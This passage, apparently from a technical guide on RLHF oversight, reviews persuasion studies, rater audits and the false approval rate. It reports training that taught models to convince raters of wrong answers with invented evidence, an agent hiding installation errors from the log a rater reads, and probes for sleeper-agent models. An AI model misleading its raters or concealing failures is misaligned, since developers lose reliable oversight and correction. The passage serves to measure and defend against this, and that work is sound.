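Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used for initial training. But two versions of GPT-4o, released months apart and thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after that stage. Telling a model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep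 canvassing, two techniques from research on human persuasion, did worse than the instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

In the experiment closest to RLHF, researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's belief. At every turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted effect. This increased the persuasive effect of the open-source models by 2.3 points on average. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching or exceeding the older GPT-4o. The gains for leading commercial models were much smaller, perhaps because their possible replies were similar.

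The same procedure reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points in the open-source models, although nobody had rewarded inaccuracy. Choosing replies by the reward model's predictions of people's reactions made the conversations more convincing but slightly less accurate. This selection was mild, because choosing the best of 12 replies supplies at most 3.6 bits of selection per reply, in the terms of the counting argument about alignment proposals, and, unlike in RLHF, the choice did not change the language model. However, this reward model selected directly for changing beliefs, while an ordinary one predicts preferences, which depend partly on whether raters spot mistakes.

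Other ways of increasing persuasion often lowered accuracy. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that almost 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

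However, falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK institute that co-ran the research, suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker ones. If so, inaccuracy is a by-product of making so many claims. This is only slightly reassuring for human feedback, since training could make explanations less accurate even if the errors don't raise the model's ratings, as long as they don't lower them.

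Transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could be used to train more persuasive models. Partly for this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues did not release most of the transcripts from their 2026 studies. A developer's store of rated answers is a similar resource, since it pairs text with people's reactions to it.

### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

A persuasion score doesn't show whether a model won people over by fair means. In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure this with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. They separated propensity (how often a model uses manipulative techniques) from efficacy (how often people change their beliefs or behaviour). They tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investment choices and health supplements.

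One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative techniques. A second group's model also had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. A third group read flip cards that also favoured one side, so the models were compared with one-sided text rather than with a neutral conversation, as in the studies above.

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3 per cent of its responses when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden goal. The study's counts also give the share of people who switched sides, among those who began on the opposite side from the one the model or cards favoured:

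| Topic | Model told to manipulate | Model with only a hidden goal | One-sided flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investment | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On policy, more than tripling the amount of manipulation barely increased success, and the difference was not statistically significant. The same was true of investment. Manipulation made a clear difference only on health, where a model with just a hidden goal did no better than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion on policy, but the model may have used them on people who were already resisting.

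A developer therefore can't judge whether raters are being misled from how often a model manipulates them. Measurements of propensity are also less reliable than measurements of efficacy. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to identify manipulative techniques, and it agreed with experts on about 95 per cent of clear cases but with human labels on only 57 per cent of a harder set. The eight techniques, which include false promises, false urgency and social pressure, are also more typical of a sales pitch than a technical explanation. An explanation of the booking program that omits the case where one booking falls inside another would contain none of them.

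In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US, so results from one country may not apply to a developer's raters in another.

Opinion change may be the wrong thing to measure when studying sycophancy. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people discuss the merits of feminism aloud with a language model. Social sycophancy, meaning the ways the model accommodated the user, was nearly universal. It was not associated with changes of opinion, though such an association is hard to detect when almost every conversation contains sycophancy. But sycophancy did affect how people experienced the conversation. That could matter more to a developer than to a political campaign, because users and raters who score an answer may partly be scoring the experience.

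### Doubts about persuasion in the real world

These experiments may overstate how persuasive AI is outside the laboratory. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) places AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships, capturing attention, swaying whole populations and inventing ideologies. Linch accepts that AI outperforms experts at narrow laboratory tasks, but gives more weight to the apparent lack of comparable effects in the world. He also doubts that giving away part of a £1 bonus is good evidence of how people make ordinary donations.

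The donation figures support that doubt. The canvassers' firm had raised an average of about £36.50 from each Save the Children donor, and people may be much more careful with that amount than with a few pence they have just been given.

Laboratory tests can also understate a model's ability. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments of the kind found on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. When contractors working for OpenAI rated the model's arguments, it ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers from Zurich secretly posted its arguments on the forum, it ranked at about the 98th. The researchers' accounts also used false identities, including that of a rape victim, so part of the difference may come from deception that an ethical experiment would rule out.

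Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he argues that it is difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to shift a view they already hold. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem. The most effective conversations in their study were long and full of information, and few people may choose to have such conversations about politics in their spare time.

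Simon is probably right about elections, but the obstacles he describes, like the other limits on political persuasion, matter much less in rating work. Participants in these experiments are paid to pay attention for a short session and give a judgement at the end. Raters work under similar conditions, so the experiments are a better guide to rating than to politics.

The doubts matter more for release decisions. An overseer may spend weeks on one and hear from colleagues who disagree, whereas the participants in these experiments heard only one side. The laboratory results don't show how much of a 14-point effect would remain if a competent person argued the opposite. The overseer would be worse off, though, if those colleagues had formed their views from the same model-written summary.

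### From changed opinions to mistaken verdicts

Developers need to know the false approval rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve. An opinion study cannot measure this rate, however accurately it measures opinion change, because a question such as whether to support a high-speed rail policy has no agreed correct answer. Someone who moves 14 points towards supporting it may have made a mistake or learned something true.

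How many approvals a given shift in opinion produces depends on where the raters started, so the same shift could ruin the ratings for one kind of task and leave them unchanged for another. Suppose raters approve a program whenever they are more than 50 per cent confident that it works, and a good explanation raises everyone's confidence by 13 percentage points. If the raters' confidence in a faulty program was spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the explanation changes the verdicts of the 13 per cent who started between 37 and 50. If they all started between 40 and 50, it changes every verdict, and if they all started below 30, it changes none.

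Comparisons add a further complication, because a rater who chooses between two answers may read two persuasive explanations. Split each answer's score into c, the part due to its visible correctness, and m, the part due to how convincing its explanation is. The lead of A over B, which the reward model's formula turns into a share of raters, is then

$$r(A) - r(B) = (c_A - c_B) + (m_A - m_B)$$

If the correct program leads by one point on visible correctness and both explanations are equally convincing, 73 per cent of raters choose it, however persuasive the model is. If the faulty program's explanation is two points more convincing, only 27 per cent still choose the correct one. The effect of persuasion on ratings therefore depends on whether wrong answers come with better explanations than right ones, and an experiment that compares persuasion with a neutral chat about recycling can't measure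 that.

Several other differences could make raters harder to persuade than the people in these studies. Raters are supposed to look for errors, and some can run the program. They also often read a single explanation without having a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, but the message alone still had an effect of about 7 points.

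Raters also know that they are judging an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A warning may do more. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), reading a warning gave participants some protection when they then talked to a model that tried to change their views. Instructions to raters could include a similar warning, but if it made them suspicious of every explanation, it would also lower their approval of correct answers.

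Other differences could make raters easier to persuade. They may judge hundreds of answers under time pressure. Training can also adapt the model to their particular habits, whereas the models in the 2026 studies followed a general instruction to provide information. However, those models were told to persuade, unlike a model in ordinary training. Opinion studies can't show whether training a model for approval would lead it to persuade without being told to.

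These results give a developer reason to test its own raters, but they do not show how often those raters are wrong. Measuring that requires tasks with known answers, such as quiz questions on which a model sometimes argues for the wrong option.

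## Measuring how often raters approve wrong answers

A developer can measure its raters' false approval rate with a rater audit, in which it mixes outputs it already knows are right or wrong into their ordinary work and records which ones they approve.

### How a rater audit works

The developer first needs a correct verdict on each output, established independently of the raters. An engineer can test the booking program on every way that two bookings can overlap. Specialists with a whole day might settle whether a medical answer is correct, which raters have to judge in five minutes. The model's own errors are better test material than planted errors, which may be easier to spot.

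Next, the model writes two explanations for every output, an ordinary one and one that argues for the output as persuasively as the model can. Because an instruction to be persuasive may not bring out the model's best effort, a developer can also ask for a dozen persuasive explanations and keep the one that the reward model scores highest, much as the 2025 experiments on political opinion selected replies. Each rater sees only one of the two explanations for a given output, with the usual time limit and tools.

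Suppose, purely for illustration, that half the outputs in an audit are right and that the raters' verdicts come out like this:

| | Ordinary explanations | Most persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that raters approve | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approve | 40% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 2 | 1.1 |
| Share of approved outputs that are right | 67% | 53% |

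The likelihood ratio of an approval is the chance that raters approve a right output, divided by the chance that they approve a wrong one. If h is the first chance and f is the false approval rate, then

$$\text{odds that an approved output is right} = \text{odds before the verdict} \times \frac{h}{f}$$

With ordinary explanations, an approval raises the odds that an output is right from even to 2 to 1, or a 67 per cent chance. If raters approved right and wrong outputs equally often, the ratio of the two approval rates would be 1 and an approval would carry no information. In this example, the persuasive explanations raise the overall approval rate from 60 to 85 per cent, which could be mistaken for progress, but they make each approval almost uninformative.

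The starting odds also matter. If nine in ten outputs are right and the ratio is 2, about 95 per cent of approved outputs are right. The rater's approval then adds little to the confidence that the model's record already provides.

A false approval rate can't be interpreted without the approval rate for right answers, since a rater who rejects everything never approves a wrong answer. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, included 15 clean copies in each of two fields to measure false alarms. Answers assumed to be right also need checking. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 answers that AI judges had flagged even though the answers avoided a false claim the researchers had introduced. The reviewers found some other real error in 22 of them and no clear false alarms.

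Developers cannot audit raters' verdicts on questions where nobody can establish the right answer, and careful review does not solve this problem. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) collected AI-made analyses that reached opposing conclusions on the same research questions. Three experts reviewed each of 40 analyses, and at least two of the three found no major error in 31 of them, including analyses on both sides of every question. Opposing conclusions cannot both be right, so the reviewers' approval of a method was poor evidence that its conclusion was correct. Developers can audit how well reviewers catch coding mistakes in AI-made research, but they can seldom audit how well reviewers judge what the results mean.

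The developer also has to decide how common the wrong outputs should be. Making half of them wrong gives the most information per verdict, but raters may notice and grow suspicious. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that experiments of this kind miss the danger that people defer to a model they know is usually right. In their study, participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always correct. After researching its answers online, participants became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

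A realistic audit would therefore keep errors about as rare as they are in ordinary work. The developer should also leave the audit verdicts out of the training data, or it will reward the misleading explanations it commissioned for the audit.

### How many wrong outputs to include

To estimate a false approval rate f to within a margin d, with 95 per cent confidence, an audit needs about

$$n = f(1-f)\left(\frac{1.96}{d}\right)^2$$

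wrong outputs. For a rate near 20 per cent and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.96/0.05)<sup>2</sup>, or about 246. A rate near 40 per cent would need 369. If only one output in twenty is wrong, raters have to work through about 4,900 outputs to meet 246 wrong ones, so a realistic audit may have to run for weeks.

The formula assumes 246 different wrong outputs with one verdict on each. If the developer instead shows each of 41 wrong outputs to six raters, that also gives 246 verdicts, but raters tend to make mistakes on the same outputs. If the verdicts on an output have a correlation of 0.6, the 246 verdicts are equivalent to only about 62 independent ones, and the margin of error doubles to 10 points.

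Comparing ordinary explanations with persuasive ones requires a full set of wrong outputs for each. Even then, if both false approval rates are near 20 per cent and each is known to within 5 percentage points, the difference between them is known only to within 7. Very low rates are even harder to confirm. If raters reject all 300 wrong outputs in an audit, their false approval rate could still be 1 per cent, which may be too high for an irreversible decision.

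### Quiz takers and a model that argues for wrong answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran the closest large experiment to such an audit, described in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They recruited 1,242 people online, 888 of whom took a quiz of ten questions on trivia, common illusions and forecasts, each with two possible answers. Some quiz takers worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, who was either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer on each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer. The rules banned web searches.

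People who worked alone answered 70.2 per cent of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 55.1 per cent when Claude argued for the wrong answer, and to 62.4 per cent when human persuaders did, a drop about half as large. When Claude argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4 per cent.

The quiz takers Claude advised scored about 69 per cent on average across right and wrong advice, barely below the people who worked alone. A developer who looked only at its raters' overall accuracy would conclude that the explanations made hardly any difference, although they had pushed verdicts strongly towards both right and wrong answers.

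Liu and colleagues also measured how often people chose the answer the persuader was arguing for. Treating that choice as an approval gives an approximate likelihood ratio, because this measure doesn't exactly match the accuracy figures. It is about six points higher than accuracy when Claude argued for the right answer. A follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3 compared it with human persuaders only on trivia and illusions.

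| Persuader | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all questions | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all questions | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| People, trivia and illusions | 89.8% | 28.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek v3, trivia and illusions | 91.9% | 34.7% | 2.6 |

Both models were at least as good as people at persuading quiz takers of right answers, but their advantage was larger for wrong ones. Agreement with a model was therefore weaker evidence that the answer was right than agreement with a person. Claude's ratio of 1.9, close to the invented ratio of 2 above, means that Claude's advice was right about 66 per cent of the time when quiz takers followed it.

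Quiz takers also varied widely around these averages. Some followed Claude on every question, and others on only one in ten. A developer that finds similar variation among its raters could send its hardest tasks to those who resist wrong explanations but still accept right ones.

Quiz takers became harder for Claude to persuade as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost roughly one point of that lead with each question, mainly because of questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had seen through one of its wrong arguments, and stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer, followed it less afterwards (60.5 per cent of the time, against 72.6). So people can learn to distrust an unreliable model, but Claude argued for the wrong answer half the time, which gave them many chances to catch it. A rater whose model errs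 once in twenty answers, and who isn't told which ones are wrong, may never learn to distrust it.

The drop in accuracy does not predict how professional raters would do, because the quiz takers could not look anything up, while a rater can often run a program or open a reference. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and Hackenburg and colleagues have since found newer systems more persuasive than human experts. Raters' own knowledge also protects them less as models improve. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment and found that people had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. An audit result therefore goes out of date when the model changes.

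### Experts looking for planted errors

Experts who expect mistakes and can inspect the original material should do better than quiz takers. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with 12 people who had teaching experience. The experts scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's score and reasoning for each quality, rated how far they agreed with it, and could revise their own scores. The researchers warned them that the assistant could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some of its scores had been replaced with others at least two points away on a five-point scale.

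The experts had been warned and had the video in front of them. They disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct scores. They caught 29 per cent of two-point errors, 41 per cent of three-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors, the largest possible.

If neutral answers count as approvals, which is a harsh measure, the experts approved 90 per cent of correct scores and 56 per cent of wrong ones, so approval was 1.6 times as likely for a correct score as for a wrong one. Their disagreement was much better evidence, because it was 4.4 times as likely for a wrong score as for a correct one. A developer with raters like these would learn more by investigating every objection than by counting approvals.

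The experts rarely acted on what they noticed, but they had already given their own scores, so they had less reason to. They revised 21 per cent of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17 per cent where it was correct. An audit should therefore record whatever the training process will use. If the reward model learns from scores, a doubt that the rater notes elsewhere won't affect it.

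The study is small, with twelve experts each judging the same 26 planted errors, for 312 verdicts in all. The margin of error on the 44 per cent figure is between 5.5 points, if all the verdicts are independent, and 19 points, if the experts all react alike. One researcher set the ground truth after reading the AI's comments, although the result held under four other ways of setting it. The researchers also dropped errors that required knowledge from outside the video, and did not try to make the planted scores as persuasive as possible. Both choices probably made the errors easier to catch than the ones a developer should worry about.

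### Raters who defend choices they did not make

Asking raters to justify their verdicts is cheaper than an audit, but it may not show whether they checked anything. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers, as raters do for RLHF. After some choices, Wu showed them a new page with the answer they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for their reasons. Each person saw four of these swaps in 20 comparisons.

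Participants failed to report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why people link Lucifer to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in was that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

The figure may overstate participants' blindness to the swaps. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that they had not picked that answer, and some may have noticed but not thought it worth mentioning. In all, 40 per cent showed some awareness, either in their written reasons or in a questionnaire afterwards. Both answers were also often mediocre, so a participant could reasonably find something to praise in each.

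Choice blindness also differs from false approval, because the swap came after the participant had chosen and many of the pairs had no correct answer. But the experiment is evidence against treating a fluent reason as proof of a careful verdict. When people missed a swap, their reasons were no shorter and took no less time to write than the reasons they gave for their real choices. A rater who approved the faulty booking program because of its explanation could probably write a sensible paragraph about why it works.

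Wu then tested how unreliable verdicts affect a reward model by reversing a random share of the labels in a public set of comparisons. Reversing 10 per cent of the labels lowered the model's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred by only 0.9 points. But the average margin by which it scored the preferred answer above the other shrank faster. The margin halved when about 16 per cent of labels were wrong for the smaller of two reward models, and when about 33 per cent were wrong for the larger.

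The reward model's formula explains the difference. If 90 per cent of raters prefer the right answer, its score is 2.2 higher than the wrong answer's. If 30 per cent of the labels are then reversed at random, 66 per cent of raters still seem to prefer the right answer, and its lead falls to 0.7. It still scores higher, which is all that accuracy measures. Persuasion is worse than random reversal because it can give the wrong answer the higher score. Standard accuracy tests cannot detect this, because they compare the reward model with human verdicts that contain the same mistake.

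### What false approvals do to training

The next three calculations use invented numbers and simple assumptions to illustrate how the kinds of errors an audit finds would affect training. They do not estimate what happens in a real system.

Suppose a developer takes 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest rating. Each rating is the output's quality plus a persuasive effect that has nothing to do with quality, and both follow a bell curve. Measure everything in standard deviations of quality, the usual unit for how widely values spread around their average. If s is the spread of the persuasive effect in that unit, the expected quality of the winner, above the average output, is

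$$\frac{2.51}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

The 2.51 is how far the best of 100 values drawn from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations.

| Spread of the persuasive effect | Gain in quality | Gain in rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Equal to the spread of quality | 1.77 | 3.55 |
| Three times the spread of quality | 0.79 | 7.93 |

With no persuasive effect, the winner is better than about 99 per cent of outputs. When persuasion varies three times as much as quality, the winner has the highest rating in the table but is better than only about 79 per cent of outputs. In that case, choosing from 1,000 outputs instead of 100 would raise the gain in quality only from 0.79 to about 1.03.

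An experiment by Wu shows a similar split. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and reward models trained on partly reversed labels picked the answers they scored highest. The more labels were reversed, the less the chosen answers improved, as scored by a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, they did not improve at all. Each faulty reward model still gave its chosen answers higher scores when it had more answers to choose from.

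In the illustration, choosing the top-rated output always helps a little because the persuasive effect is unrelated to quality. If worse outputs tend to come with better explanations, this choice can be worse than picking at random. With a persuasive spread of three and a correlation of −0.5 between persuasion and quality, the top-rated output is on average about 0.47 standard deviations worse than a random one. A developer can audit for this by checking whether the model's explanations win more approvals for wrong outputs than for right ones of similar apparent difficulty.

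Training can create such a correlation, because it rewards any change that wins more approval. Let p be the share of outputs that are right. The overall approval rate is

$$A = p\,h + (1-p)\,f$$

Raising the share of right outputs by one point adds h − f points to the approval rate, while making wrong outputs one point more convincing adds 1 − p points. With the earlier figures (h at 80 per cent, f at 40 per cent and half the outputs right), the first change adds 0.4 points and the second adds 0.5. If both are equally easy to achieve, training favours making wrong outputs more convincing over producing more right ones.

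Raising f then increases the imbalance. Once f has reached 60 per cent, another point of correctness adds only 0.2 points of approval, while another point of convincingness still adds 0.5. The incentive is reversed for a model that is already right 90 per cent of the time, because at the original rates another point of correctness adds 0.4 points and another point of convincingness adds only 0.1. The same raters could therefore train one model towards honest competence on easy tasks and towards persuasion on hard ones.

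The two changes are rarely equally easy. If the model can't get better at solving a problem, it can only improve its explanation. Wen and colleagues saw false approvals rise during RLHF, but we can't predict from the formula alone how far they will rise. The formula leaves out the penalty for drifting from the reference model. It also leaves out explanations that help raters recognise right answers as well.

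### Why more raters may not help

Averaging more verdicts removes mistakes that differ from rater to rater, but leaves the ones raters share. Suppose each rater's score contains an error with a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation), and any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error of n raters is

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

If the errors were independent, averaging ten raters would reduce the variance from 1 to 0.1. With a correlation of 0.6, again an invented figure, ten raters reduce it only to 0.64 and a hundred to 0.604. No number of these raters can bring it below 0.6, while two independent raters would bring it to 0.5.

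Raters can make the same mistake because they all read the same persuasive explanation or because they all lack the same knowledge. One teaching video used by Dong and colleagues placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the account as essentially correct when they scored it on their own, but the AI system caught the mistake. If each expert independently missed such an error 56 per cent of the time, all 12 would miss it only about once in a thousand cases.

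A developer can measure how much its raters' errors overlap by giving several of them the same wrong outputs. If each rater independently approves 40 per cent of wrong outputs, three raters will all approve about 6 per cent. If all three instead approve the same 25 per cent, a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it appears.

Judges who make different mistakes help more than extra judges of the same kind. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI review systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. However, Litvak did not count false alarms, which also accumulate when objections are pooled. Ten independent reviewers who each wrongly object to 10 per cent of sound papers would together object to 65 per cent.

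All seven errors that no AI reviewer caught were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of adding a mistake. Human reviewers may do better, but the result is consistent with the faulty booking program, whose explanation could mislead just by leaving out the nested booking.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also approve wrong outputs because they never saw the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses raters who reason well about incomplete information. In its main example, an AI agent installs software while a rater reads the log. If the installation fails, the agent can let the error message appear or redirect it so that the log stays empty. An empty log might mean that the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation.

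As an invented example, suppose a visible failure is worth −1, a hidden failure −2 because it is harder to repair, and no attempt 0. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure will value the log at −0.4. That is higher than the −1 for an honest error message, so the agent learns in training to hide errors. The honest message would be valued more highly only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 50 per cent. In the paper's simulations, which also included a penalty for hiding errors, the agent switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

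The general result compares two averages. Let J be the true average value of the agent's behaviour and J<sub>obs</sub> the average value that raters believe it has. The gap between them is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate:

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

Training on the raters' verdicts maximises J<sub>obs</sub>. If the resulting behaviour looks better than the truly best behaviour but is worse, the gap between the averages has grown. Either raters now overestimate the agent more, or they underestimate it less. An increase in overestimation is the deceptive inflation described earlier. The paper calls the other failure overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to show raters that it is doing well. For example, an agent might fill the log with details nobody wants, or a doctoral student might spend a whole weekly meeting proving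 that they did last week's work.

The quantities in an audit are the special case where every output is either right or wrong and raters either approve or reject it. The average overestimate is then the share of all outputs that are wrong and approved, or (1 − p)f, and the average underestimate is the share that are right and rejected. If the approval rate rises during training but correctness does not, raters must be approving more wrong outputs, rejecting fewer right ones, or both. Finding out which requires checking the outputs against ground truth.

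The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what raters see, and that raters prefer, with some random error, whatever seems most valuable given their beliefs. Real raters are less consistent, so *When Your AIs Deceive You* treats this model of them as optimistic.

In principle, a developer could correct for raters' limited view by modelling what they believe when they see each log. In the paper's simulations, this correction was applied to four cases where standard RLHF had failed, and it produced the best behaviour in three, one of them partly by luck. The remaining case involved an agent that hides errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the developer cannot learn from any number of ratings that people would value the two outcomes differently. The method also requires the developer to know what raters believe,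 and nobody knows this for a realistic task.

An audit of agents should give raters the same logs and summaries they normally get, while someone else uses the full record to determine whether the agents' work was correct. If a second group of raters sees the full record and wrongly approves far less work, missing information was the main problem, and training raters to challenge the agents' arguments would not have fixed it.

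## Checking whether training has taught a model to mislead the people who rate it

A rater audit measures the false approval rate for one version of a model. To find out whether training is making raters' mistakes more common, a developer has to compare versions. The developer can save several during a training run and follow three measures across them:

1. the training score, which is the reward the model earns
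2. human approval, which is the share of outputs that raters accept
3. correctness, which is the share of outputs that are right according to ground truth

If the training score and raters' approval rise while correctness stays flat, the model has probably become better at convincing them without becoming better at the task.

### Running the three-curve test

Training already produces the training score. The other two curves need tasks with known answers that the model hasn't trained on, and raters who don't know which version of the model wrote each output. No rater should judge the same task twice, since they may remember what they worked out the first time.

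| Training score | Human approval | Correctness | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises about as much | Training is working. |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Flat or falls | The model exploits the reward model in ways that raters see through. |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falls | Raters are probably approving more wrong outputs. |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Rises | The model is improving, but its explanations don't show raters why it is right. |

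Before blaming the model for a rise in approval, the developer should check the false approval rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve. But that rate can rise just because training has corrected errors that raters usually catch. Suppose an early version gets 100 tasks wrong. In 60 of them the error is obvious and raters approve 20 per cent, and in the other 40 it is subtle and they approve 70 per cent, so the false approval rate is 40 per cent. Training then corrects 50 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else. Among the 50 outputs that are still wrong, the rate is now 60 per cent, although no explanation has become more convincing. Comparing the two versions only on tasks that both got wrong removes most of this effect, but not all of it, because the later version may have made a different mistake on the same task.

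### Reading questions and programs

Wen and colleagues tracked all three measures using human raters. They were looking for "U-Sophistry" (unintended sophistry), their term for when training makes a model better at convincing raters of wrong answers without being meant to.

The experiments used reading questions and programming problems. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For each question, the model picked one of two answers and argued for it. The programming problems came from the APPS collection, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

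For the reading questions, the researchers trained models on scores from two different reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments about such passages. The other was a general reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. They based the rule on the students in their pilot study, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The rule's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

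For each set-up, raters then judged outputs for 250 questions, some produced before training and some after. For the reading questions, 35 people hired through a freelancing site had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

| Source of the training score | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
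|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. The false approval rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 in each set-up, so the margin of error on each rise is roughly 13 points if the verdicts are independent. All three rises are larger than that, including the headline figures of 24.1 points for reading and 18.3 for programming. The changes in approval are less certain because a rise of 6 points on 250 questions could be due to chance.

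Approval alone would also have understated the damage from the task-specific reward model. Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points, while the raters' error rate rose by 15.6. If correctness stayed exactly level, approved wrong answers grew by about 11 percentage points as a share of all outputs and approved right answers fell by about 5, so the raters had become worse at recognising both wrong and right answers.

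The raters were still trying when they checked the trained model's work. Those judging reading answers used the full three minutes for both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for most raters in all three set-ups (71, 76 and 90 per cent), so a few gullible people did not cause the result, though the last figure describes only ten students.

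The outputs suggest how raters went wrong. Both versions of the model invented evidence about the passages, but the untrained model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Its arguments for wrong answers were also often inconsistent, and one had switched to defending the other answer by the end. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented statistics looked authoritative. The trained model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on tests. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

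Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the model for being correct. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false approval rate rose much less than in the main experiment. This control is worth copying where a developer has the resources, because it separates the effect of a flawed score from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

### Looking inside the model instead

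A developer might hope to avoid paying raters by detecting deception inside the model with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether it is in a particular state. Earlier researchers built one from two short exchanges in which somebody asks a model whether it is a helpful AI, and the model answers yes in one and no in the other. They took the difference between the model's activity in the two exchanges and measured how far its activity pointed in that direction while it wrote code. They tested the probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. The probe had a 99.3 per cent chance of ranking a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

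Wen and colleagues replaced the simple difference with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result. The probe still worked on the sleeper agent, but on their own trained model it did little better than guessing. One likely reason is that a sleeper agent switches between two ways of behaving, which a probe can detect. A model that has drifted towards convincing outputs doesn't switch like this, and may have no internal sign that a particular program is wrong. So a probe's success on deliberately deceptive models is poor evidence that it would catch unintended sophistry.

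### What the reward model never saw

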